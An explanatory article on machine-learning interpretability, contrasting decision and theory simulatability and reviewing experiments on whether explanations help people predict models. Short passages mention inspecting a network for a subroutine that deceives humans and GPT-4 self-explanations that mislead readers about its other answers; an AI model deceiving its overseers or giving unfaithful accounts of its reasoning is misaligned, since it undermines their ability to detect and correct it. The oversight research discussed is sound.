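# Explaining a model's decisions and knowing its algorithm: decision simulatability and theory simulatability

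## What is the difference between following a model's decision and knowing its algorithm?

Simulatability is a test of whether a machine learning model is interpretable. A model passes if a person can work through its calculations by hand, in a reasonable time, and reach the same output. The usual form of the test comes from Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). In the 2019 forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, Matthew Barnett argued that people who ask for interpretable models may want either of two things. The first, which Barnett called decision simulatability, is to be able to follow what a model does with an input. The second, theory simulatability, is to know the model's method well enough to carry it out themselves, without the model in front of them.

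A trained model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a refusal, using behaviour learned from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for any input. In a neural network, most of the parameters are weights. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the new numbers to the next layer. The arithmetic is simple, but a large network has billions of weights, and a single weight usually means nothing to a reader.

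A decision tree consists of yes-or-no questions about the input. The answer to each question determines which question comes next, until the path ends at a leaf, which holds the output.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method for choosing moves in games. The tree is the branching set of possible moves and replies, and is unrelated to decision trees. From the current position, the program simulates many games, records how well each first move does, and starts more of its later games with the moves that have done well. When time runs out, it typically plays the move it has tried most often. In the basic version, the program finishes each simulated game with random moves.

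### Lipton's criterion

Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word. He proposed several meanings and grouped three of them under "transparency", by which he meant some understanding of how a model works.

Lipton defines simulatability as transparency of the whole model at once. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". The person already has the parameters, so the only limit is time. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought human cognition is so limited that people's estimates of a reasonable time would differ by several orders of magnitude at most.

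On this criterion, a model's size matters more than its type. Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a big enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noticed that the size of a whole tree differs from the length of a path through it. A tree with 20 questions on every path can have about a million leaves, so a person could follow one input through it in a minute or two but could not take in the whole tree. He therefore suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for one prediction.

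A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might pick out patients with blood pressure above some level. A model can be easy to follow without being decomposable. The forum overview *Interpretability in ML* describes a tree only three questions deep, trained on images of digits with the 784 raw pixel values as inputs. It classified half the images correctly, clearly more than an equally small tree that used meaningful features such as the number of corners. Anyone can follow the pixel-based tree, but it is a mystery why it tests those particular pixels.

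Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, is about the learning procedure that produced the model. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge on a unique solution, but Lipton wrote that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep neural network would work on a new problem.

Later writers kept Lipton's three terms but changed some of the meanings. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, use "algorithmic transparency" for understanding the procedure the model follows to generate its output, which is much closer to what Barnett was after than to what Lipton meant. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the three, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The pixel tree is a counterexample under Lipton's definitions. The meaning of simulatability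 has stayed fairly stable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still takes it to mean that a person can inspect the entire model and calculate its output, so the study limits the depth of its decision trees.

### The objection from game-playing programs

If a strong MCTS program met Lipton's criterion, a person could work through its calculations in a reasonable time, play the resulting move, and so play as well as the program. People cannot do this, so the program is not simulatable, and anyone who equates interpretability with simulatability has to call it uninterpretable. Barnett thought this was wrong because people do understand MCTS. They can say what it does at every step and why, but they cannot carry out the steps fast enough.

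He drew a general conclusion from the example, which was that a simulatable model "must also be at a human-level or lower". A commenter on the post replied that this isn't quite true. Training could in principle turn up a radically simple way of modelling the data that no person had thought of. Once somebody had found it, people could step through it with ease, and the model would be both superhuman and simulatable. (The commenter added that deep learning doesn't work this way.)

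The game of Nim has such a rule. Two players take turns removing one or more objects from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. To win, a player writes the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and always leaves a position in which every column contains an even number of ones. A child can learn this method in an afternoon and then beat any adult who doesn't know it, from any position that can be won.

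So the general conclusion fails. But Barnett only needed the example, which still holds, because there is at least one procedure that people understand completely and cannot simulate in reasonable time. Barnett took this as a reason to change the definition. Lipton had come close to the same point three years earlier, when he remarked that some arguments against black-box models seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks. He took it as a reason to be careful about giving up predictive power for transparency.

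### Barnett's two definitions

Under Barnett's definition, a model has decision simulatability if a person can work through its procedure step by step and get the model's output for every input. This is close to Lipton's criterion. Barnett does not repeat Lipton's time limit, but the contrast with MCTS makes no sense without one, since a person with unlimited time could step through any procedure.

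Barnett introduces theory simulatability with a loose description: the person may not be able to run the algorithm perfectly in their head, but would say that they could run it "given enough empty scratch paper and time". He then defines it tentatively, as "something like" the ability of a human to operate the algorithm with a pen and a blank sheet of paper after studying it for a few hours. When the study period ends, the person loses access to the source of information about the algorithm. The sheet is blank so that people can't pass by copying. Nobody can memorise a large set of weight matrices in an afternoon, so a person who passes must have worked out how the model makes its decisions.

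Sorting some familiar cases makes the difference plain.

| Case | Decision simulatability: can a person with the model to hand follow it to its output in reasonable time? | Theory simulatability: can a person study it for a few hours, then run it on blank paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | Yes | Yes |
| Large decision tree | Yes, if each path is short | No, there are too many questions to remember |
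| MCTS | No, there are too many imaginary games to play out | Yes, though it may take ages |
| Ordinary neural network | No, there is too much arithmetic | No, there are too many weights to remember |

The large tree example came from a commenter, who pointed out that a tree too big to memorise fails Barnett's test just as a network does. Barnett agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones. The entry for MCTS is correct for the plain method. But programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, combine the search with neural networks that evaluate positions and suggest moves, and a person with blank paper could not reproduce those networks.

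The large tree and MCTS get opposite answers in both columns, so neither kind of simulatability guarantees the other. The test for decision simulatability limits a person's time but lets them consult the model's parameters. In the test for theory simulatability, the person has unlimited time but must work without consulting anything, so their success depends on whether the algorithm is short enough to learn.

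### One decision or every decision

Barnett's use of "decision simulatability" shifts in the post. His definition requires a person to reach the right output for any input. But when he discusses its uses, he describes researchers who want to extract "the reasoning behind ML decisions", and he talks about why specific systems made decisions. Reproducing every output and giving the reason for a particular one are different abilities, and a person can easily have either without the other.

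Suppose a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant that her debts are too high relative to her income. If that is true, she has a reason for the decision, but she still couldn't calculate her own credit score or anyone else's. The pixel tree is the reverse case. A person can follow it from the first pixel to the answer "7", but the only reason they could then give is that three pixels were darker or lighter than some threshold.

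"Decision simulatability" is the ability to step through what the model does on an input and reach the same output, while a "decision explanation" is an account of why the model gave that output.

Researchers commonly distinguish local explanations, which describe how a model behaves at or near one input, from global explanations, which describe how it behaves across all inputs. Belle and Papantonis note that local explanations typically approximate the model around one input and may not hold for the model as a whole. For example, Lipton warns that a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output, may look very different if you move a single pixel. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes the harsher claim that most methods then available would at best produce explanations that are reliable locally but misleading globally.

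A decision explanation is local, but both of Barnett's definitions are global, so his distinction is not the same as the one between local and global. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) classes Lipton's simulatability as global because it is about grasping the entire model, and Barnett's phrase "for any input" makes decision simulatability global too. He contrasts a local question (why did the system do that?) with a global one (what procedure is it running?) only in his remarks about purpose.

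### Mechanistic transparency

The closest earlier idea to theory simulatability is Daniel Filan's "mechanistic transparency". Filan proposed it in 2018, the year before Barnett's post, while at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group in Berkeley (CHAI, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, 2018). Filan later said that the idea was probably influenced by conversations with Chris Olah, who was already distinguishing "mechanistic" interpretability from the standard kind.

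Filan wanted tools that would produce something like pseudocode from a trained neural network. Pseudocode is an informal description of a program that a developer can read without running it. It could contain high-level steps such as "sort" or "detect cats". Each step would have its own pseudocode, and so on, until each piece of the network was small enough to understand with pen and paper within an hour.

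Filan required the result to be faithful, meaning that replacing every high-level step with its full description should give back the original network, or one so close that the differences don't matter. The steps also have to mean something to a reader. Describing a 256-layer image classifier as "apply the first 128 layers, then apply the other 128" is perfectly faithful but doesn't help anyone understand it. Filan wanted steps such as detecting edges, using the edges to detect floppy ears, and using the ears to judge what the picture shows.

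The common ground with Barnett is the aim of understanding a model's internal structure well enough to know how it behaves on arbitrary inputs, and Filan accepted a description in nearly those terms in a separate forum exchange. Barnett himself presents the extraction of pseudocode as one route to theory simulatability, though he predicts that it is "really hard to do in general". Filan endorsed that account in the comments as a description of how he currently thought about mechanistic transparency, while confessing that he hadn't reread his own post and expected to find it painful. (He later did reread it, and was pleased.)

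Still, the two ideas differ for big programs. Filan allows an hour with pen and paper for the smallest pieces, while Barnett allows a few hours for the whole algorithm. A faithful description that ran to ten thousand clear pages could satisfy Filan but not Barnett, because no reader could reproduce it from memory. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reviews the methods of the field now known as mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their outputs. The field does not require that anyone be able to memorise the answer.

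Barnett drew his distinction for a practical reason. He wrote that most research on simulatable models focuses only on decision simulatability, and gave the example of tree regularisation, which trains a network so that a small decision tree can approximate it. He thought this useful to researchers who want to know the reasoning behind a model's decisions now. He thought it less useful for safety, because in the long term people won't much care why a specific system made a specific decision, so long as they know that such systems "aren't running any bad cognitive policies". He did not define a bad cognitive policy, but Filan's proposal includes a plausible example, a subroutine for deceiving humans, which developers could look for in the pseudocode before deploying the system.

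## Is "could a person run it on paper?" a sound test?

Barnett's post defined theory simulatability by what a person can do with a pen and blank paper after a few hours of study, and commenters raised several objections. Barnett conceded a good deal and wrote that he hadn't wanted people to take the definition too seriously. But at least one of the objections shows that the definition fails as he worded it.

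### Anyone with enough paper can run any program

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. It can run any program written in an ordinary programming language, and a person with enough time and scratch paper can do whatever it does. One commenter therefore couldn't see what distinction Barnett was drawing, since a person can work through both MCTS and a neural network on paper.

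Barnett agreed that every algorithm is simulatable in principle and said that "practically simulatable" might be a better phrase for what he meant. Someone who studies an image classifier's weight matrices for an hour and then tries to classify new images with only pen and paper will fail, unless the network is tiny. Someone who spends the hour studying MCTS can then use it to play a game.

Philosophers of science have debated a similar test. Paul Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if we imagined it slowed down until a human could examine each step. Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that checking a long program this way could take longer than a human lifetime, so the program stays opaque in practice. She attributes the opacity to size and complexity rather than speed, because even the simplest calculation runs too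 fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and logs.

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) distinguish explanation from understanding. One of their examples is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. They argue that a list of all its weights and input values, together with the rule that it outputs the most probable class, explains why it gave an image a particular grade, because the grade follows deductively from these. A bigger network makes the explanation longer and harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. In these terms, the commenter was talking about explanation and Barnett about understanding.

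Barnett's reply is awkward, though, because he applies practical limits to study time and memory but waives them for the run itself, which "may take ages". Creel's complaint about Humphreys seems to apply to Barnett too. The best defence is that nobody needs to finish the run, because a person who plays out the first few imaginary games correctly, and knows how to go on, has shown that they know the method.

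### Is the real property compressibility?

The same commenter thought the natural distinction between MCTS and a network was compressibility, because only MCTS has a short description. Barnett agreed that this was close to his idea. The commenter then gave a reason the two ideas might differ, which depends on a formal measure called Kolmogorov complexity.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

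K(x) = the minimum of len(p), over all programs p that output x.

For a model, x could be the file of its weights or a list of its outputs on every possible input. The choice matters because two networks can produce the same list by different algorithms. A million characters of "01" repeated have very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description that is much shorter. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter strings to serve as programs, so at least one string has no shorter program, and fewer than one in 500 can have a program at least ten bits shorter.

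A short description may exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose a cryptographic generator uses a secret 256-bit key to fill a file with a billion digits. The generator and the key together form a short program that produces the file. But a person who sees only the digits would have to guess the key from 2^256 possibilities.

No program can even tell, for every string, whether a shorter description exists. *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity* (Brandt, 2024) proves this by contradiction. Suppose a program could recognise every incompressible string, meaning every string that no program shorter than itself can print. A second program could then use it to search all strings in order of length and print the first incompressible one longer than the second program's own code. But the second program is shorter than the string it prints, so that string isn't incompressible, and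 the recogniser can't exist.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use K in place of Barnett's test. Finding a short description of a network shows that the network is compressible, but failing to find one, even after years of searching, doesn't show that it is incompressible. And if a short description exists but nobody can find it, K will be low even though no human could learn the algorithm from the weights.

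The commenter wanted to measure "de facto compressibility" instead. Their first suggestion was a speed prior, which Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe as essentially a probability distribution that gives low probability to strings no program can compute efficiently. Later the commenter settled on Kt complexity, a measure due to Leonid Levin that adds running time to length:

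Kt(x) is the minimum of len(p) + log t over all programs p that output x, where t is the number of steps p takes.

The logarithm is base 2, so adding one bit of length raises the score as much as doubling the running time. A 1,000-bit program that finishes in about a million steps scores 1,020. A 900-bit program that needs 2^200 steps scores 1,100, so the longer program has the better (lower) score.

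The formula comes from a search through all programs, which Filan and colleagues describe in phases. Phase i runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i − len(p)) steps. In phase 30, a 10-bit program runs for about a million steps and a 20-bit program for about a thousand. A program p that takes t steps to output x does so in phase i exactly when len(p) + log t is at most i. So Kt, rounded up, is the number of the phase in which the search first produces x. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so every extra bit of Kt roughly doubles the search time.

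Unlike K, Kt is computable, but the computation is slow. Brandt proved that no program running in time proportional to a string's length can decide whether the string's Kt is below a given number. Filan and colleagues found that the speed prior built directly on Kt is computable in doubly exponential time but not in polynomial time.

Barnett should like that Kt barely penalizes slow methods such as MCTS, since a run of a billion billion steps adds only about 60 bits. But Kt accounts for the time a program takes to run, and the commenter was worried about the time it takes someone to discover the program. The generator with the secret key is short and quick, so the Kt of its billion digits is tiny for a string of that length, even though a person has no hope of finding the key.

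Kt also leaves out what people can learn and remember. A paragraph of 375 characters and a list of 900 random digits each take up about 3,000 bits. Most people could learn the gist of the paragraph in a minute or two, but only someone with a highly trained memory is likely to memorize the digits. What the learner already knows matters too. A chess player can follow the instruction "look at captures first", but someone who has never seen a board can't. Program length similarly depends on the machine that runs the program, though switching from one universal machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, enough to describe the old machine to the new one. Theorists can ignore those bits for very long strings, but they could make up most of what a person has to learn in an afternoon.

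Even a person who can run a very short program may not know why it works. The blog Computational Complexity (2023) describes a hypothetical world where P = NP, so every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Researchers could then find the smallest circuit of logic gates for a hard problem, such as planning the shortest tour of many cities, but would have no idea why it worked. The computer scientist Ryan Williams replied that they could also find the shortest proof that it worked. People might not understand the proof either, but proof-checking software could confirm it.

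Barnett's test has the same weakness. The blank sheet forces people to work out how a model makes its decisions, as he expected, but only when the model is too big to learn by rote. Anyone can memorise the three-question pixel tree in a few seconds and run it perfectly without knowing why those pixels matter.

### Rebuilding the network

Training usually starts from random weights, which come from a formula that turns one starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers. Someone with the training code, the training data and the seed could therefore repeat the training and get the same network, although on real hardware small differences in the order of the arithmetic can change the result. A commenter concluded that a person with unlimited time and paper could rebuild the network and then use it.

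Barnett first answered that the person would end up with a different network unless they had memorised the initial weights. When the commenter brought up the seed, Barnett said that it would presumably be "big and complicated". It usually isn't, and programmers often use a single small integer. He then gave a better answer, which was that the person would also have to memorise all of the training data and labels. Nobody could do this in an afternoon if the data were a million labelled photographs.

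But this answer only works if the data are hard to memorise. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned only from games it played against itself, so all its training data follow from the rules of the game, the training code and the random numbers. A determined student could plausibly learn those, though perhaps not in a few hours, and with unlimited paper could regenerate every game and every weight. AlphaZero's network would then come very close to meeting Barnett's definition of theory simulatability as worded, and a simpler self-play program would fully meet it. Barnett can't have wanted this, because the student would know nothing about how the finished network judges a position until they had rebuilt it, and would then have a huge number of weights they couldn't interpret.

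The example also counts against compressibility. The training program and its seed are a short description of the weights, so K is low. Kt is also low, because even a training run of 10^24 steps adds only about 80 bits.

Another commenter claimed that deep networks are basically theory simulatable for anyone with access to the training data. Barnett agreed, but replied that this was "just another way of saying that the training procedure is transparent". People want to understand the model. I think this answer is right, but it amends the definition by requiring the person to run the learned algorithm without first repeating the training that produced it. Creel similarly distinguishes at least two algorithms in a machine learning system, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. Researchers can know exactly how the first works and still not know how the second classifies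 an image.

### Large trees and simple searches

The commenter who pointed out that large trees fail Barnett's test also concluded that people who accept the test can't keep calling decision trees interpretable. They could build a new tree from data, but they could build a new network that way too. Barnett pointed out that tree regularisation penalises large trees. The commenter replied that any tree with decent accuracy on a complex task like image classification will be large.

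Each extra level of a full tree adds one question to every path but roughly doubles the size of the tree, so trees quickly become too large to memorize. In the earlier example of a full tree with 20 questions on every path, a person can follow one path in minutes, but the whole tree contains 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 questions. Suppose a student with a perfect memory learned one question every ten seconds. In four hours they would learn 1,440, enough for a full tree of depth 10 but not one of depth 11.

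This assumes that the tree has no pattern. Suppose its questions cover 20 separate facts, and the output depends only on whether the number of yeses is odd or even. The tree still needs all 1,048,575 questions, because every fact can change the answer. Yet a person can replace it with one rule, which is to count the yeses and check whether the total is odd or even. The length of the shortest description that someone can find and learn is a better guide to theory simulatability than the number of questions in the tree.

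Minimax, a method for choosing a move in a two-player game, is the opposite case, because a person can learn it from one page of instructions without being able to follow its decisions in reasonable time. The player looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores each position at the end, for example by adding up the value of the pieces. They then work backwards, assuming that they will choose the move with the best score for themselves and that the opponent will choose the one with the worst score for them.

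If each player always has 35 options, looking four moves ahead means scoring 35^4 = 1,500,625 final positions. At ten seconds each, this takes about 174 days of nonstop work. Looking six moves ahead takes more than 580 years. A standard shortcut called alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that can't affect the choice. If the player looks at the best moves first, pruning cuts the four-move search to 2,449 final positions, or just under seven hours. But even in this ideal case, looking eight moves ahead takes nearly a year.

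### When only half the program is learnable

AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, combines a tree search with a neural network. For each new position, the network estimates who will win and gives a probability for each possible move, and the search uses these numbers to choose which moves to explore next. A person could learn the search rule in an hour, but with only blank paper they would be stuck at the first position because they couldn't get the network's numbers.

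The whole program therefore fails Barnett's test. That result is correct, but it hides that the person knows quite a lot. If they could send each position to the network and get the numbers back, they could run everything else by hand. It would be more useful to apply the test to each part separately and report which parts pass.

How much the person fails to understand depends on how much the decision relies on the network. The forum essay *limits to legibility* claims that the network is the most important part of AlphaGo. Its output is something like a feeling about how promising a position is, formed by a huge number of past games. The essay also points out that someone could modify AlphaGo to show a few lines of play that agree with the network's evaluation. These might well convince a viewer, who would still have only a superficial idea of why the network rated the position that way.

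### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel divides the subject more carefully than Barnett does, into three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. She argues that a person can have any of these without the others.

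Theory simulatability is closest to Creel's functional transparency. Decision simulatability has no exact counterpart, but Creel discusses Lipton's criterion under structural transparency and criticizes it. Lipton's wording could mean that a person only has to trace one prediction, so a model might count as transparent because somebody could follow the one input that immediately produces an error message. If a person has to be able to trace every possible path, they need to know how the parts of the program fit together, and Creel thinks we should ask for that knowledge directly. Barnett's phrase "for any input" rules out the one-prediction reading but still leaves that requirement implicit.

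Her examples also show that a person can pass the pen-and-paper test, and so know the algorithm, without knowing whether the program follows it. To find that out, somebody has to compare the two. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that cosmologists hadn't known about. Knowing the algorithm would not have revealed these errors, which were in the code. Cosmic rays can also flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, and studying the algorithm or the code won't show that this happened on a given flight.

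Large climate models raise a further difficulty because programmers add local fixes, or kludges, to make the parts work together. These fixes often have no theoretical motivation, but they can change what the model computes. A scientist who leaves them out and learns only the tidy algorithm the model may seem to have has learned a different algorithm from the one it runs.

Creel's categories are looser than Barnett's in one respect. She says that LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around that input, provides a kind of functional transparency. She concedes, however, that the original model never builds such a linear model when it makes a decision. A doctor who reads LIME's list of the three or four symptoms that mattered most to one diagnosis could not use it to diagnose the next patient as the network would. Creel also gives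 no way to check whether somebody has functional transparency, whereas Barnett provides a test that people can fail, using a few hours of study and a blank sheet of paper.

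## How well do explanations let people predict a model's decisions?

Experiments on simulatability usually measure whether a person arrives at the model's output, because it is much harder to tell whether the person has stepped through every calculation in the model, as Lipton's criterion requires. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

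They use two tasks, both adapted from a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predict the model's output for an altered version of the input. For example, a participant might read that a model refused a woman a loan because her debts were too high, then predict whether it would have refused her with half the debt.

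People can often predict an output without any help from the explanation. If a bank's model approves 80% of applicants, someone who always answers "approved" will be right 80% of the time. Researchers therefore need a control condition, in which people make the same predictions without the explanation. The explanation's contribution is the difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

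If people predict 70% of a model's decisions correctly without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 percentage points. A misleading explanation can make the gain negative. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier study had included a control in which people saw the same examples without explanations.

### Following a model in plain view

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) kept close to Lipton's criterion by letting participants see the whole model while they worked. The models were decision sets, or collections of separate if-then rules. Some matched an alien's symptoms to medicines, and others matched its circumstances, such as whether it was the weekend, to foods. The researchers used aliens so that participants couldn't answer from what they knew about human patients or tastes.

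For some questions, participants had to predict what the model would recommend. For others, they had to judge whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or whether changing one fact about the alien would change that verdict. The researchers recruited 900 people, 150 for each of six experiments, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because the others got too many practice questions wrong.

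New concepts, meaning combinations of facts that could recur in several rules, slowed people down most. Each extra concept added about six seconds to an answer, and going from one to five added roughly 20 seconds. Making the model bigger, with more rules or more items in each rule's output, added around ten seconds. Mentioning the same facts in more of the rules added a few seconds at most, and that effect wasn't statistically significant. These effects ranked in the same order for medicines and foods and for every kind of question.

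Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules named a concept, defined it once and then used the name than when the rules spelled the combination out each time. They had expected the names to make the rules easier to read. This is a slight problem for Filan's pseudocode, which depends on named steps. But a name like "detect floppy ears" already means something to a reader, and Lage and colleagues wanted further experiments on whether familiar concepts would change the result.

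None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. People could follow the bigger models but needed longer, so the limit was Lipton's "reasonable time". The biggest decision sets had only ten rules. If each extra rule kept adding about a second, a person would need nearly an hour and a half to get through a set of 5,000 rules.

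People had more trouble working out how a changed fact would affect the model's recommendation than working out the recommendation itself, even though they could see the whole model. Questions about a changed fact took between 9 and 21 seconds longer on average, and people got more of them wrong.

### Simulating a model and catching its mistakes

One reason to want a model that people can simulate is that they might notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran experiments with 3,800 participants, pre-registering their hypotheses before collecting the data.

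Participants estimated apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. Some participants saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. In each group, half saw the coefficients and half saw a black box. For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The apartments and the displayed predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

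In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they didn't follow the model any more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

They were no better at catching its mistakes either. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

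Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people failed to notice the strange apartment because the coefficients gave them too much to look at. In their fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the clear model and the black box essentially disappeared. People shown a clear model also corrected its mistakes better in the third experiment, where they had to estimate every price themselves before they saw the model. The problem therefore seems to have been a lack of attention. Someone who can calculate that three bathrooms add $1,050,000 still has to ask whether that makes sense for a one-bedroom apartment.

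### Explanations of neural networks

Hase and Bansal asked participants to predict the outputs of neural networks. The participants saw only some of the networks' outputs and explanations of those outputs. One network classified short excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Another predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, each student looked at 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. Next, they saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted its output on the same new inputs again. They never saw explanations of the inputs they were tested on, because many explanations give the answer away. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the network's output on altered versions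 of inputs and saw explanations only of the originals.

Hase and Bansal also chose test inputs so that the network was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A student who ignored the network and always gave the correct answer would therefore predict about 50% of the network's decisions.

They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME, which Creel discusses, gives weights to the features that mattered most near one input. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the same output whenever it applies. The Decision Boundary method shows a series of small edits that would flip the output. The Prototype method uses a network that classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples, and shows the closest example. The Composite explanation combines the other four.

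The table shows the gain from each method in percentage points. The first two columns of numbers group the answers by data, and the last two group the same answers by type of test. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| | Film reviews | Income data | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
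| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the twenty gains are significant, and chance would produce about one even if none of the methods had any effect. The samples are also small, and the uncertainty interval for the LIME result runs from roughly 2 to 20 points. So the experiment gives some evidence that LIME helps with tables of data, but very little that any of these methods helps people predict a network that processes text.

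Students also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones helped. They rated the Composite explanations among the highest, although these had no clear effect on accuracy. A company that chose explanations by asking users which they liked could end up with ones that don't help users predict the model's decisions.

### When a model explains itself

Large language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked whether these explanations let a reader predict how the model would answer other questions. They called this property counterfactual simulatability.

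In one of their examples, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that bacon is pork and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, since the explanation applies equally to it, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but it leads the reader to the wrong prediction.

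To measure this, the researchers had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. People then judged whether the explanation, together with common sense, implied an answer to each one. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about pigs and chopsticks, so the researchers would discard that question. They calculated two scores from the questions that remained:

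precision = the share of questions on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of questions

If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%. One of the similarity measures used for generality is the share of words that two questions have in common. Leaving out small words like "is" and "to", the questions "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" contain six different words between them and share three, so their similarity is 1/2. If these were the only two questions, the generality would also be 1/2. An explanation that covered sandwiches, shoes and religious holidays would score higher because its questions would have fewer words in common.

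An explanation needs to be both precise and general. "I answered yes because the question was about a BLT in Casablanca" might be very precise, but it would barely help a reader predict the model's answers to other questions. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between explanations' precision and generality scores.

On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, precision averaged about 80%. GPT-4's explanations were somewhat more precise than GPT-3.5's. Precision did not clearly differ between reasoning written before the answer and explanations written after it. This surprised the researchers, who had expected reasoning written first to reveal more about the decision.

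The 80% is hard to interpret because the experiment had no control condition. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so if the related questions were equally difficult, a well-informed person who never read the explanations might have done nearly as well. The gap was wider on a second task, in which the models chose the better of two replies to an online post. Precision on that task averaged 89%, but the models picked the reply people preferred only 67% of the time.

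The score is at least lower for bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent. These ratings had a correlation of about 0.02 with precision, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Different people's ratings correlated with each other at nearly 0.4, so noise in the ratings can't explain the result. Training a model to produce explanations that people approve of may therefore not make its behaviour more predictable. For this reason, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, asks separately whether an explanation reads well, whether it helps the user do something, and whether it reflects how the model reached its output.

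### Replacing people with language models

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the people with small trained programs and reproduced Hase and Bansal's ranking on the income data, with LIME first, Anchor second and no explanation last. But the programs were far more accurate than the students. With 100 training examples, programs given LIME explanations got every prediction right, compared with 82% for people. The programs were also given an explanation of the same input they were tested on, which Hase and Bansal had deliberately avoided, so they may have succeeded partly by reading the answer from the explanation.

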